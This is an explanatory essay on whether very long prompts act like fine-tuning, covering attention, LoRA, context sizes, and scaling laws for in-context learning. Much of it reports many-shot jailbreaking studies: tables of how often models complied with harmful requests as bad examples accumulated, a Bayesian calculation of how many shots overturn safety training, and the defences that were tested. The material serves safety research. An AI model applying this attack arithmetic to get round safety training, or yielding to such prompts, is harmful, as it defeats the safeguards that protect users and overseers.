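# Whether Very Long Contexts Make In-Context Conditioning Behave Like Fine-Tuning

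## What would it mean for a long context to behave like fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text available to it when it answers. A developer can change the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, or through in-context conditioning, which uses text in the prompt or conversation and leaves the weights unchanged.

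For several years, in-context learning and fine-tuning were easy to tell apart because a prompt had room for only a few examples, while a fine-tuning dataset could contain thousands. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the number of examples a prompt can hold now approaches the size of entire training datasets, which makes long prompts a potential alternative to fine-tuning. If a model can be given the same data through a prompt or through fine-tuning, does it still matter which one is used?

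Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers in a clipped, formal style and has 500 sample dialogues written that way. It makes two copies of the model. The prompted copy gets all 500 dialogues before each customer's question. The trained copy is fine-tuned on the same dialogues and then gets only the question. Each dialogue in the prompt is a shot, meaning one worked example of a behaviour or task. Many-shot prompting means giving a model dozens to thousands of shots in one context.

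### What happens in the prompted copy

A program first splits the text into tokens, the smallest units the model processes, which are often only parts of words. The context window measures how many tokens the model can process at once (Gartenberg, *What is a long context window?*).

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a step with the name of attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token at position t, it compares the query with the key of every token up to t, and takes an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches:

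output(t) = Σ a(t,i) · v(i), with a(t,i) = exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(j)/√d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and both sums run over all positions up to t. The shares a(t,i) add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. Real models run many of these operations in parallel in every layer and do further computation on each vector afterwards, but attention is the only step at which one token can affect another.

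A token's keys and values do not depend on later tokens, so the model can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. For the prompted copy, the cache holds the 500 dialogues as a very long table of keys and values. The dialogues affect the reply only through attention to this table, and the weight matrices do not change.

### What happens in the trained copy

Fine-tuning starts from a measure of error. The model assigns some probability to the response that a sample dialogue actually contains, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that probability. A response with probability 0.5 has an NLL of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of about 4.6, so lower means more expected. The training program works out how the NLL would change with a small change in each weight, then moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it:

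W ← W − η · ∇L(W)

L is the average NLL over a batch of dialogues, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. The program repeats this update for each batch in the set, often going through the whole set several times. The company can then delete the dialogues, because their effect is now in the weights W.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that takes fewer resources, freezes the original matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of about 66,000 trained numbers, or 0.4% of the number in W. The correction then has rank at most 8, meaning it can change W in at most 8 independent directions, which limits what LoRA can learn. Subtracting BA restores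 the original model.

An experimenter can use NLL to compare the copies as well as to train one of them. Both copies assign probabilities to responses, so the experimenter can measure how likely a clipped, formal reply has become in each.

### Five senses of "behaves alike"

People who call a long context "like fine-tuning" may mean quite different things by it.

1. The two copies could give the same outputs on the demonstrated task. Hand both a new customer question and compare the replies, by NLL or by some score of quality. This is the easiest sense to test and the one that most experiments have tested. Bertsch and colleagues, for instance, gave Llama-2-7b (a small open model from Meta) examples from the same datasets by prompt and by fine-tuning, and compared accuracy on held-out questions. The match was not perfect, since the fine-tuned models had a special output layer for choosing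 among labels and the prompted ones wrote the label out as text, under a constraint that allowed only valid labels.

2. They could generalise alike to other tasks. Ask both copies for a poem, a piece of code or an answer in French. Many rules fit the 500 dialogues equally well: "be formal with customers", "be formal always", "write short sentences". Two copies that match on customer questions may have picked up different rules, and customer questions alone would never reveal it.

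3. They could resist challenge equally. A user might tell the copy to drop the formal manner, or, where the examples taught a fact, argue that the fact is false. In the prompted copy the challenge sits in the same context as the dialogues and competes with them for attention. In the trained copy it is up against the weights. It is tempting to infer that the trained copy must be the more stubborn, but the original training also taught both copies to follow instructions, so one has to test it.

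4. They could represent what they have learned in the same way internally. Researchers often check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to read off a property, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. Having a representation and being able to use it are separate matters. In one test in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to predict the next token from a structure laid out in the context, and a longer context of 1,500 did not help them. That is very short by current standards, so the result leaves long contexts open.

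5. The effect could persist once the text is gone. Within a single session the two copies differ here by construction, and no experiment is needed to find out. Delete the dialogues and their cache, and the prompted copy is the original model again, weight for weight. The trained copy keeps its style. (One wrinkle is that the prompted copy's own earlier replies, if they stay in the conversation, go on acting as examples.) The company can imitate persistence by pasting the dialogues in afresh every time. It can also use context distillation, which trains a model without a context to give the outputs it gave with one, but then it has changed the weights after all.

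The other four senses are empirical, and a longer context could in principle narrow the gap in any of them, though not necessarily in all of them together. For taught facts, researchers use the term "belief depth" to cover the third and fourth senses and part of the second. Belief depth is how far an implanted claim affects related reasoning, survives challenge and resembles real knowledge in the model's internal representations. The usual way to implant such a claim in the weights is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true.

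### How much fits in a context in late 2026

The standard version of Llama 2, from 2023, has a context window of about 4,000 tokens. Google's developer guide *Long context* describes the growth from 8,000 tokens in earlier models to 32,000, 128,000, and then 1 million with Gemini. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1 million tokens later, in 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

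The largest developers now offer context windows of about a million tokens, a size that Gemini reached first. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for all four of its latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small, cheap Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives up to 1 million. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* cites the same limit, for input and output combined, from the model card for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched in November 2026. Some smaller companies offer larger windows. In July 2026, the startup Refiant launched Protea with a claimed window of 10 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

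Converting tokens to shots requires the length of a typical example. In the datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used, a chat dialogue with a one-line summary averages 168 tokens, and a short customer query to a bank, with its label, averages 27. For documents, Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Models differ in how they split text into tokens, so the figures below are rough.

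| Context window (tokens) | Example | Dialogues | Labelled bank queries | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Llama 2 | 24 | 150 | 10 |
| 128,000 | Later models in Google's account | 760 | 4,700 | 320 |
| 400,000 | GPT-5.2 | 2,400 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon | 6,000 | 36,000 | 2,500 |
| 10,000,000 | Protea | 60,000 | 365,000 | 25,000 |

At 168 tokens each, the company's 500 dialogues total about 84,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a current context window. Some whole training sets now fit too. The bank-query dataset's 10,003 training examples total about 274,000 tokens, though the dialogue dataset's 14,732 would need around 2.5 million. Google estimates that 1 million tokens would hold eight average English novels or the transcripts of more than 200 podcast episodes.

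The prompted copy must reread the 84,000 tokens on every request, a cost the trained copy avoids. At OpenAI's listed price of $1 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, this adds about 8 cents per request. But the same page lists fine-tuning as unsupported for that model, so an outside developer can change its behaviour by example only through the context. To the extent that a long context acts like fine-tuning, withholding fine-tuning restricts outsiders less than it appears to.

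### Reasons to expect convergence, and reasons to doubt it

The first evidence for convergence is how well models do at a task when a long prompt demonstrates it. Bertsch and colleagues took a Llama-2 model adapted to an 80,000-token window and increased the number of examples in the prompt (shots) from 10 to 1,000, which raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five classification datasets. Performance kept rising past 2,000 shots and came close to that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples, sometimes passing it. Some known quirks of prompting also faded. Shuffling the examples changed less than half as many answers at 1,000 shots as at 10. On a dataset of bank queries, picking relevant examples for each question instead of using a random set raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one shot but only 4.9 with 1,500. This is roughly what one would expect if the model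 were coming to treat the examples as a body of data, with no single example mattering much. Google likewise tells developers that many-shot prompting performs similarly to fine-tuning for a specific task. There are also theoretical arguments for convergence. If a model acts like a Bayesian reasoner, enough examples should overwhelm its prior (the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence), whether they come through the prompt or through training. Some algebraic results also express the effect of a context as an implicit weight update, the change of weights that would give the same output with the context removed. The effect of added shots often follows a power law, changing as a fixed power of their number, which gives some reason to expect more from longer windows.

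However, nearly all of the experimental evidence just mentioned concerns outputs on the demonstrated task, and even there the gains level off. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stopped improving much on the bank queries at about 50 to 70 shots per label, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total. A 70-billion-parameter model got worse at the largest number of shots, and gains on machine translation, where the output is open-ended, were small. They suggest that attention only takes a weighted average, so once the examples have identified the task, further ones are mostly redundant. Bertsch and colleagues blocked most long-range attention between the examples, left the final question free to attend to all of them, and kept nearly the same performance. This suggests that the model mainly looks up relevant examples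 and does not combine them into a general rule, as one would hope training does. Grouping the examples by label also lowered one model's score by 25.7 points at 1,169 shots, so performance on a long prompt can still be sensitive to how the examples are arranged. Models may also use less of a large window than its size implies. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites evidence that the effective length can be shorter than the nominal length when the model has had too little training on widely separated tokens, and Google concedes that its models are less accurate at retrieving many separate facts than one. This objection may be weakening, given that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over 256,000 to 1 million tokens. But a model could use a long context well and still use it quite differently from its weights.

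## How does the effect of examples grow with their number?

The power law mentioned above comes mainly from *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 safety study by Anil, Durmus and colleagues. They put growing numbers of examples of bad behaviour into the prompts of several models and measured how far each model copied it. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.) Fine-tuning had trained the refusal into the weights and the examples demonstrate the opposite, so the number of examples needed to overcome the refusal roughly measures how much context it takes to offset that training.

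### The 2024 measurements

The models were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all long since superseded. Anil and colleagues ran three kinds of test: requests for harmful help, yes/no questions that bring out traits such as psychopathy, and ordinary questions that a corrupted model would answer with an insult. On the harmful requests, a handful of examples did almost nothing to Claude 2.0. With 205 examples it complied with most requests in three of the four categories:

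| Shots | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The success rate was still rising at the longest of these prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. In the other tests, the models' behavior changed after fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples, and all five models gave psychopathic answers almost every time after roughly 128.

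Success rates are too coarse to show what happens at the start, since a model that complies once in a thousand tries and one that complies once in a million both score 0%. NLL picks up the difference. For each number of shots n, the researchers averaged the NLL of a harmful response over many requests, and found that it followed

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that the curve never drops below, however many examples are added. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

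They then ran the same measurement on six harmless question-answering datasets, including logic, trivia and common sense, using the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. NLL again fell as a power law. They took this as some evidence that the jailbreak is ordinary in-context learning applied to bad examples. If so, it may be hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning.

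The exponent α differed a great deal between tasks. NLL fell by several factors of ten over the range tested on the yes/no questions, but by well under half on paragraph-long harmful answers. This is partly because the study summed NLL over all the tokens of one particular answer, and an insult can be worded in many ways. A model may insult the user most of the time and still give any single insult an NLL of around 100. A shallow NLL curve can therefore accompany a large change in the success rate.

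Model size also mattered, though its effect is less clear than the headline result suggests. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so each added example had more effect. But for an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues found that a formula with the same exponent at every size, and only a lower floor for bigger models, fit well on two standard datasets, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. Whether a larger model learns faster from its context or only starts out better seems to depend on the task.

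### Intercept and slope

Take logarithms of both sides, with K at zero, and the power law becomes

log NLL = log C − α · log n

This is a line with intercept log C and slope −α. The intercept says how unlikely the behaviour is before the examples have had much effect. The slope says how quickly further examples make it likelier. Rearranging gives the number of shots needed to reach a chosen NLL:

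n = (C / NLL)^(1/α)

If α is 0.5 and C is 4, so that NLL = 4 · n^(−0.5), reaching an NLL of 1 (a probability of 37% for a single response) takes 16 shots. If safety training doubles C to 8, the same NLL takes 64 shots, four times as many. Doubling C always multiplies the number of shots needed by 2^(1/α), which is 16 for an exponent of 0.25 and about 1,000 for an exponent of 0.1. Halving the exponent while leaving C at 4 instead produces a curve that starts at the same NLL but falls more slowly.

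| Shots | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

(The entries are the probabilities of the response, computed from the formula.)

A higher intercept therefore protects a model only until its context window can hold the extra examples needed. That may be enough if the window is short. But windows have grown by a factor of several hundred since 2023, and a fourfold increase in shots is small by comparison. A slope of zero would protect at any length, because extra examples would have no effect. A high enough floor K would also work at any length. If K is 5, for example, the probability of the response can never exceed 0.7%.

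One technical wrinkle is that the simple power law has no value at zero shots, where n^(−α) is infinite. People speak loosely of the intercept as the "zero-shot" level, but in the formula C is the NLL above the floor at one shot. Anil and colleagues also fitted a bounded version,

NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

which starts at C + K with no examples, stays nearly flat until n approaches the constant n_c, and then falls as a power law. It matched the data better at small n, though as they point out, it also has one more number to adjust.

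### Training against the examples

Ordinary safety training, by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning (which rewards good responses and penalises bad ones), raised the intercept and left the slope roughly unchanged. Anil and colleagues then targeted this exact attack by fine-tuning a model to respond well to prompts containing up to 10 bad examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The intercept again rose and the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt gave the same result in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for a general audience, says this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

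In the same experiment, the researchers also tested the fine-tuned model on prompts full of good examples. Before fine-tuning, adding good examples made a good response more likely. Afterwards the slope was zero, because the model had already learned from training what the examples showed. The prompt and the training data can therefore replace each other when they agree, but their effects add up when they disagree. In that case, training moved the starting point, and the effect of the examples grew from there at nearly the same rate as before.

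Changing the prompt worked much better than changing the weights. In one setting, with 205 bad examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Putting a warning before and after the prompt cut this to 2%, while putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt only cut it to 54%. If the model simply tallied the evidence for each kind of behaviour, a couple of paragraphs would be unlikely to outweigh 205 examples. The model seems to treat the warning as an instruction about what to do with the examples. The study did not include the comparison needed here, which is giving the same warning to a model fine-tuned on the 205 bad examples.

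### Newer models

Months later, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour in the presence of bad examples effectively neutralised the attack, even at 256 shots. Either a much higher intercept or a flatter slope could produce such a low success rate at a given length.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, examined how fine-tuning affects the slope. (Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study.) Using up to 48 shots, they found the same power law in the original Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of attacks with good responses and normal conversations, flattened the slope. On the insults test the slope disappeared, going from −0.013 to 0.001. On one set of harmful questions a slight downward slope remained, and they projected that the attack would start to work again at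 about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, four times what they could fit in the window. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples.

This contradicts the 2024 finding that fine-tuning does not change the slope. The results may differ because Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to 10 shots and tested beyond that range, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts of up to 49 or 65 shots, depending on the dataset, and tested within it. A model may learn to ignore bad examples only up to about the prompt lengths it was trained on. If so, the scaling law describes models not trained at the length in question, and developers can alter it by training on longer prompts. Neither experiment settles this, since neither varied the training length alone.

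*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. At 256 shots, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, after rising slowly from 32 shots. Llama 3.1 8B was far more vulnerable, with a peak success rate of 63.5% at 64 shots. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports a rise from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, but its main results already list 39.5% at 32 shots, so the amount of growth in that model is doubtful. Larger commercial models have thus become more resistant but not immune, and the direction of the effect is the same as in 2024. These tests did not include the flagship models of late 2026.

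Chen and colleagues also found that an example's position matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding one example of a refusal to a prompt with 32 bad examples reduced the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when the refusal came at the start, to 42.5% when it came in the middle of the bad examples, and to 4.2% when it came at the very end, after the harmful request. With the refusal at the end, the rate stayed at about that level or below up to 256 shots. The 20 refusals in the 2024 study may have had so little effect because they all came first. The last few lines of a context can count for more than everything before them, whereas training normally shuffles the examples so that none has a privileged position.

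### Where growth stops

Outside safety research, the main early study was *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), in which Agarwal and colleagues increased the number of examples in a prompt from a few to hundreds. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), by Salim, Carlin and colleagues, they found strong gains on many tasks and results comparable to fine-tuning on some, including translation into languages with little written data. They also tried to reduce the need for human-written examples, for instance by using reasoning that the model had produced itself. But the best score sometimes came from fewer examples than the maximum. Salim and colleagues add that such studies usually draw the examples and the test questions from the same source, which makes the method look better than it is.

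Some levelling off in accuracy is expected. In the first column of the table above, the 768 examples after the 256th add only ten percentage points, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A plateau in accuracy is therefore compatible with a power law in NLL. But the formula C · n^(−α) + K never rises with n, so it cannot explain cases where more examples make a model worse.

Upasani and colleagues found both continued gains and early plateaus. With Llama 3.3 70B, adding examples kept helping on tasks where the answer has a strict form, such as extracting named fields from documents and web pages, or answering questions that require counting and arithmetic over a passage. On multiple-choice science questions and school mathematics, a few examples improved results sharply and further ones added little. When the examples contained worked reasoning for very hard science questions, accuracy rose up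 to 4 examples, then levelled off and fell.

The choice and order of examples also affected the results. Across 10 random orders of the same bank queries, accuracy varied by 2 to 3 percentage points. Choosing the 77 examples most similar to each question gave the best results of all, ahead of prompts with thousands of examples. As the number grew, similar examples became repetitive, and a random selection held up better. Most of this rests on one dataset and two models, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the 77-example result is odd if one thinks of the prompt as a training set, because people do not usually expect to improve a fine-tuned model by discarding nearly all of its relevant training data.

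For tasks that need several steps of reasoning, the kind of model matters more than the number of examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 128 worked solutions. Ordinary models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave erratic results and often got worse with more examples. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly improved: Qwen3-14B went from 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning per problem. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with 128 examples. Results on these reasoning tasks also became more sensitive to the order of the examples as their number grew, unlike results on classification tasks. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that going from a few examples to 250 or 400 brought no gain and some loss on mathematics and science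 questions, partly because the model made more formatting mistakes in its answers. The paper suggests that many examples help most on specific, unfamiliar tasks, and that a strong model has little to gain on problems like those in its training data.

### How much of a long context models use

Salim and colleagues tested context windows of up to 1 million tokens by having two small open models translate to and from Javanese and Sundanese. They repeatedly doubled the amount of example text, from 128 tokens to about a million. Translation quality improved until somewhere between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, then stayed flat, so the models got nearly all the benefit from the first few per cent of their windows. Once the examples filled more than half the window, quality dropped, in some cases below the score with no examples, and one model began to produce abnormally long outputs. The researchers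 chose models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters, partly to save memory, and larger models may well maintain their quality with more examples.

Irrelevant or misleading examples may cause such losses, but length by itself also seems to hurt performance. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (November 2026), replacing random examples with longer ones retrieved for each problem cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, to match the total length of the random ones, brought accuracy back to about 68%. Performance also declined when the added text consisted only of repeated, suitable examples.

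The effect of adding examples also depends on the task. *AdapShot* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues that separated tasks where the model can rely on a few similar examples from tasks where it has to learn from all of them. Models could handle 64,000 tokens on the first kind of task, but some were already getting worse at 16,000 tokens on the second. This weakens the comparison with fine-tuning, which is supposed to learn from all the examples. Good scores on finding a passage in a long document do not show that a model can learn from all the examples in its context.

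Some of the shortfall comes from training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models on classifying items from tables of data. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8%, with a decline after 64, and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7%. A model with extra training on many-shot prompts improved by over 15%, and continued to improve up to 1,024 examples. All of these models are transformers that rely on attention, so the early plateau in the other models cannot be due to attention's averaging alone, as Upasani and colleaguesIed favoured. Developers could presumably train a model to make better use of many examples.

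One theoretical explanation for the pattern comes from *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025), which splits a model's loss into two parts. The first is the error that even a perfect predictor would make with the information in the context, and it falls as the context gets longer. The second is the error the model adds by failing to make full use of that information, and it grows with length. Past some length, the second part grows faster than the first shrinks, so adding context increases the loss. This length is greater for stronger models, so a decline measured in a 7-billion-parameter model need not begin at the same length in a frontier model.

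Examples can also be less informative than their number suggests. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked this out for a simplified form of attention that has to infer a linear relationship from ℓ noisy examples. If each example resembles its neighbours, and the final question is unrelated to them, the prompt is worth only

ℓ_eff = ℓ · (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

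independent examples. Here ρ is the amount of noise, and k₂ measures how strongly the examples resemble one another, with a value of 1 when they are independent. With ρ at 0.1 and k₂ at 3, 1,000 examples do the work of about 355. A company's 500 customer dialogues might suffer from something similar if they all came from the same week and the same two employees, although the formula itself holds only for the simplified setting. Correlated data reduce what one can learn by other methods too, including ordinary regression, so this counts against long prompts only in part.

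A model may learn less from each example than it could. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers to infer a curve from noisy points, a task for which the best possible method is known. The transformers needed about as many examples as the best method to reach a rough answer, but often 1.5 times as many to reach a precise one. Their error keeps falling as examples accumulate, so the error alone does not show this inefficiency. Joo and Klabjan argue that the inefficiency is built into in-context learning and that larger models would not remove it. However, the tests used prompts up to twice as long as those in training, which may account for some of the gap.

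### The curve for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning also has diminishing returns. The curve researchers usually fit to them, which *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) takes from earlier work, is a power law with a floor. Loss falls quickly with the first training examples, then flattens towards a level that more data cannot reduce. The 2024 jailbreaking study uses the same formula, with shots in place of training examples.

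The resemblance goes further. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models, of 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples of translation, summarisation and general instructions. The plain power law fitted poorly at the low end, where the first few hundred or thousand examples made little difference. They proposed instead

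L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

where D is the number of training examples, E is the floor and β is the exponent. D_l stands for the amount of relevant data that the model has in effect already learned from its original training. Until D^β is large compared with D_l, new examples hardly affect the loss. The average error of the fit dropped from 0.036 to 0.007, with no increase in the number of adjustable constants.

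Like the bounded power law for shots, this formula gives a loss that starts flat, falls steadily on logarithmic axes, and then levels off at a floor. When both exponents equal 1, the two formulas are identical, with n_c corresponding to D_l. If that constant is 1,000, 100 examples remove 9% of the reducible loss, 1,000 remove half, and 9,000 remove 90%, whether they are in the prompt or in the training set.

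But only the formulas are similar, and the measurements behind them have little in common. The tasks and models differ, and the jailbreaking curves run from one shot to a few hundred, while the fine-tuning curves begin at 200 examples. Lin and colleagues also searched for the best training settings at each dataset size, so their curve shows what well-tuned fine-tuning can achieve. The prompting experiments had no equivalent search. Showing that shots and training examples have the same effect would require similar constants for the same model on the same data. The shapes of the curves also differ, since the fitted fine-tuning curve falls all the way to its floor, whereas several of the prompting curves turn back up as the window fills.

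### Why a shared curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism

Power laws with floors turn up wherever a system averages over a growing sample, and Anil and colleagues give an example from inside a transformer. In their toy model, one attention step collects a vector v_i from each of the n shots and takes the plain average:

h_n = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n

The shots affect the rest of the model only through h_n. As n grows, h_n approaches the average over all possible shots, and its typical distance from that average shrinks as 1/√n. To a first approximation, random errors in opposite directions cancel out, leaving an error that depends on the square of the distance and so shrinks as 1/n. The expected probability of the demonstrated response therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1, and so does the NLL. This happens through averaging alone, without any weight changes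 or gradient steps.

The researchers also describe a second mechanism that would produce the same curve. Every prompt begins with a special start token, which always receives some attention. As shots accumulate, its share of attention shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the output moves towards what the shots alone would produce. This also gives a power law with exponent 1, even if all the shots are identical and there is nothing to average out. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning predict falling curves as well. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the same growth as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, although their derivation is only a first-order approximation. The shape of the curve is consistent with all of these accounts, so it can't be used to choose between them. The exponents might be more useful, since the toy model in its simplest form predicts a value of 1 and the measured values vary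 widely, but the researchers left testing the proposed mechanisms to future work.

Performance can improve with more examples for different reasons, even when every example is in the prompt. Chung and colleagues compared prompts containing the examples most similar to the question with prompts containing the least similar ones. On bank queries, similar examples consistently gave better results, as expected if the model finds a close match and copies its label. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, similar examples gave worse results than either dissimilar or unselected ones, probably because two problems can look alike but need different methods. Yet reasoning models still improved on the mathematics as examples were added, so the improvement did not come from having a closer match to copy.

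## Does Bayesian updating explain why enough evidence overturns training?

Several accounts fit the curves from the many-shot experiments, but the Bayesian account is unusually specific about how fine-tuning changes them. On this account, a model reading a prompt in effect assigns a probability to each task it might face, or to each sort of speaker it might imitate. Training sets these probabilities in advance, and each shot is evidence that shifts them. Training and context would then act on the same probabilities, and a long enough context could cancel any finite amount of training.

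### The argument in odds

Consider two hypotheses about the assistant whose replies the model is predicting: that it complies with harmful requests, and that it refuses them. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of the first hypothesis after n shots of compliance:

odds after n shots = prior odds × Rⁿ

R is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable each shot is if the assistant complies than if it refuses.

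Suppose safety training leaves prior odds of one to a million, and R is 1.1, so each shot is weak evidence. The odds become even when 1.1ⁿ reaches a million, at n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) = 13.8 / 0.095, or about 145 shots. If further training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, an attacker needs another ln(1,000) / ln(1.1), or about 72 shots.

| Shots | Probability of compliance, prior odds of one to a million | Prior odds of one to a billion |
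|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.001% |
| 145 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 170 | 92% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 16% |
| 217 | 99.9% | 49% |
| 250 | over 99.99% | 96% |

The number of shots needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the behavior, so the attacker needs the same 72 additional shots for each further thousandfold cut in the prior odds. At 168 tokens per dialogue, 217 shots take about 36,000 tokens. A million-token window fits 6,000 dialogues, which could overcome prior odds of one to 10²⁴⁸ if R stayed at 1.1 throughout. R matters far more than the prior. If R is 1.01, reaching even odds takes about 1,390 shots, and if R is exactly 1, no number of shots is enough.

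### Why a text predictor might work this way

The best-known reason to expect Bayesian behaviour comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Most documents stick to one subject and format. A model that predicts them well must therefore work out from the opening what kind of document it is reading, which they call the latent concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given a prompt that pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian, the model can recognise this pattern and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In symbols,

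p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

with the sum running over all concepts. As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the concept behind them.

Xie and colleagues proved this for documents generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r converges to a negative number, this relative weight shrinks exponentially, as in the worked example. However, a prompt made of separate examples differs from ordinary documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each jump slightly misleads the model. The proof requires every example to provide more information about the concept than the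 jump obscures, which is easier when examples are long.

The proof also assumes that the model already has the right concept, with a prior above zero. In small transformers trained on artificial documents from five concepts, accuracy on prompts from those concepts rose with the number of examples (up to 64) and the length of each example, as predicted. In-context learning failed when the prompt came from a concept outside the five. It also failed in models trained on a single concept, which had never had to infer which concept they were reading.

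### What post-training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the argument into a formula that they could fit to measured curves. For two tasks, one can write it as

p(n) = w · P⁺ + (1 − w) · P⁻, with w / (1 − w) = (ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) · (P⁺ / P⁻)^(K·n)

p(n) is the probability of the demonstrated response after n shots, and w is the posterior probability of the demonstrated task. ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors of that task and its rival, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of the response under each task. K is an efficiency constant that allows a shot to count for more or less than one full update. In the worked example, R is (P⁺ / P⁻)^K. If P⁺ is 0.9 and P⁻ is 0.1, a K of 0.043 gives an R of 1.1.

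The formula distinguishes three ways that post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant) might affect an unwanted behaviour. Lowering ρ⁺ delays the behaviour's return, lowering K slows the return, and lowering P⁺ limits how far the behaviour can return, however many shots are given.

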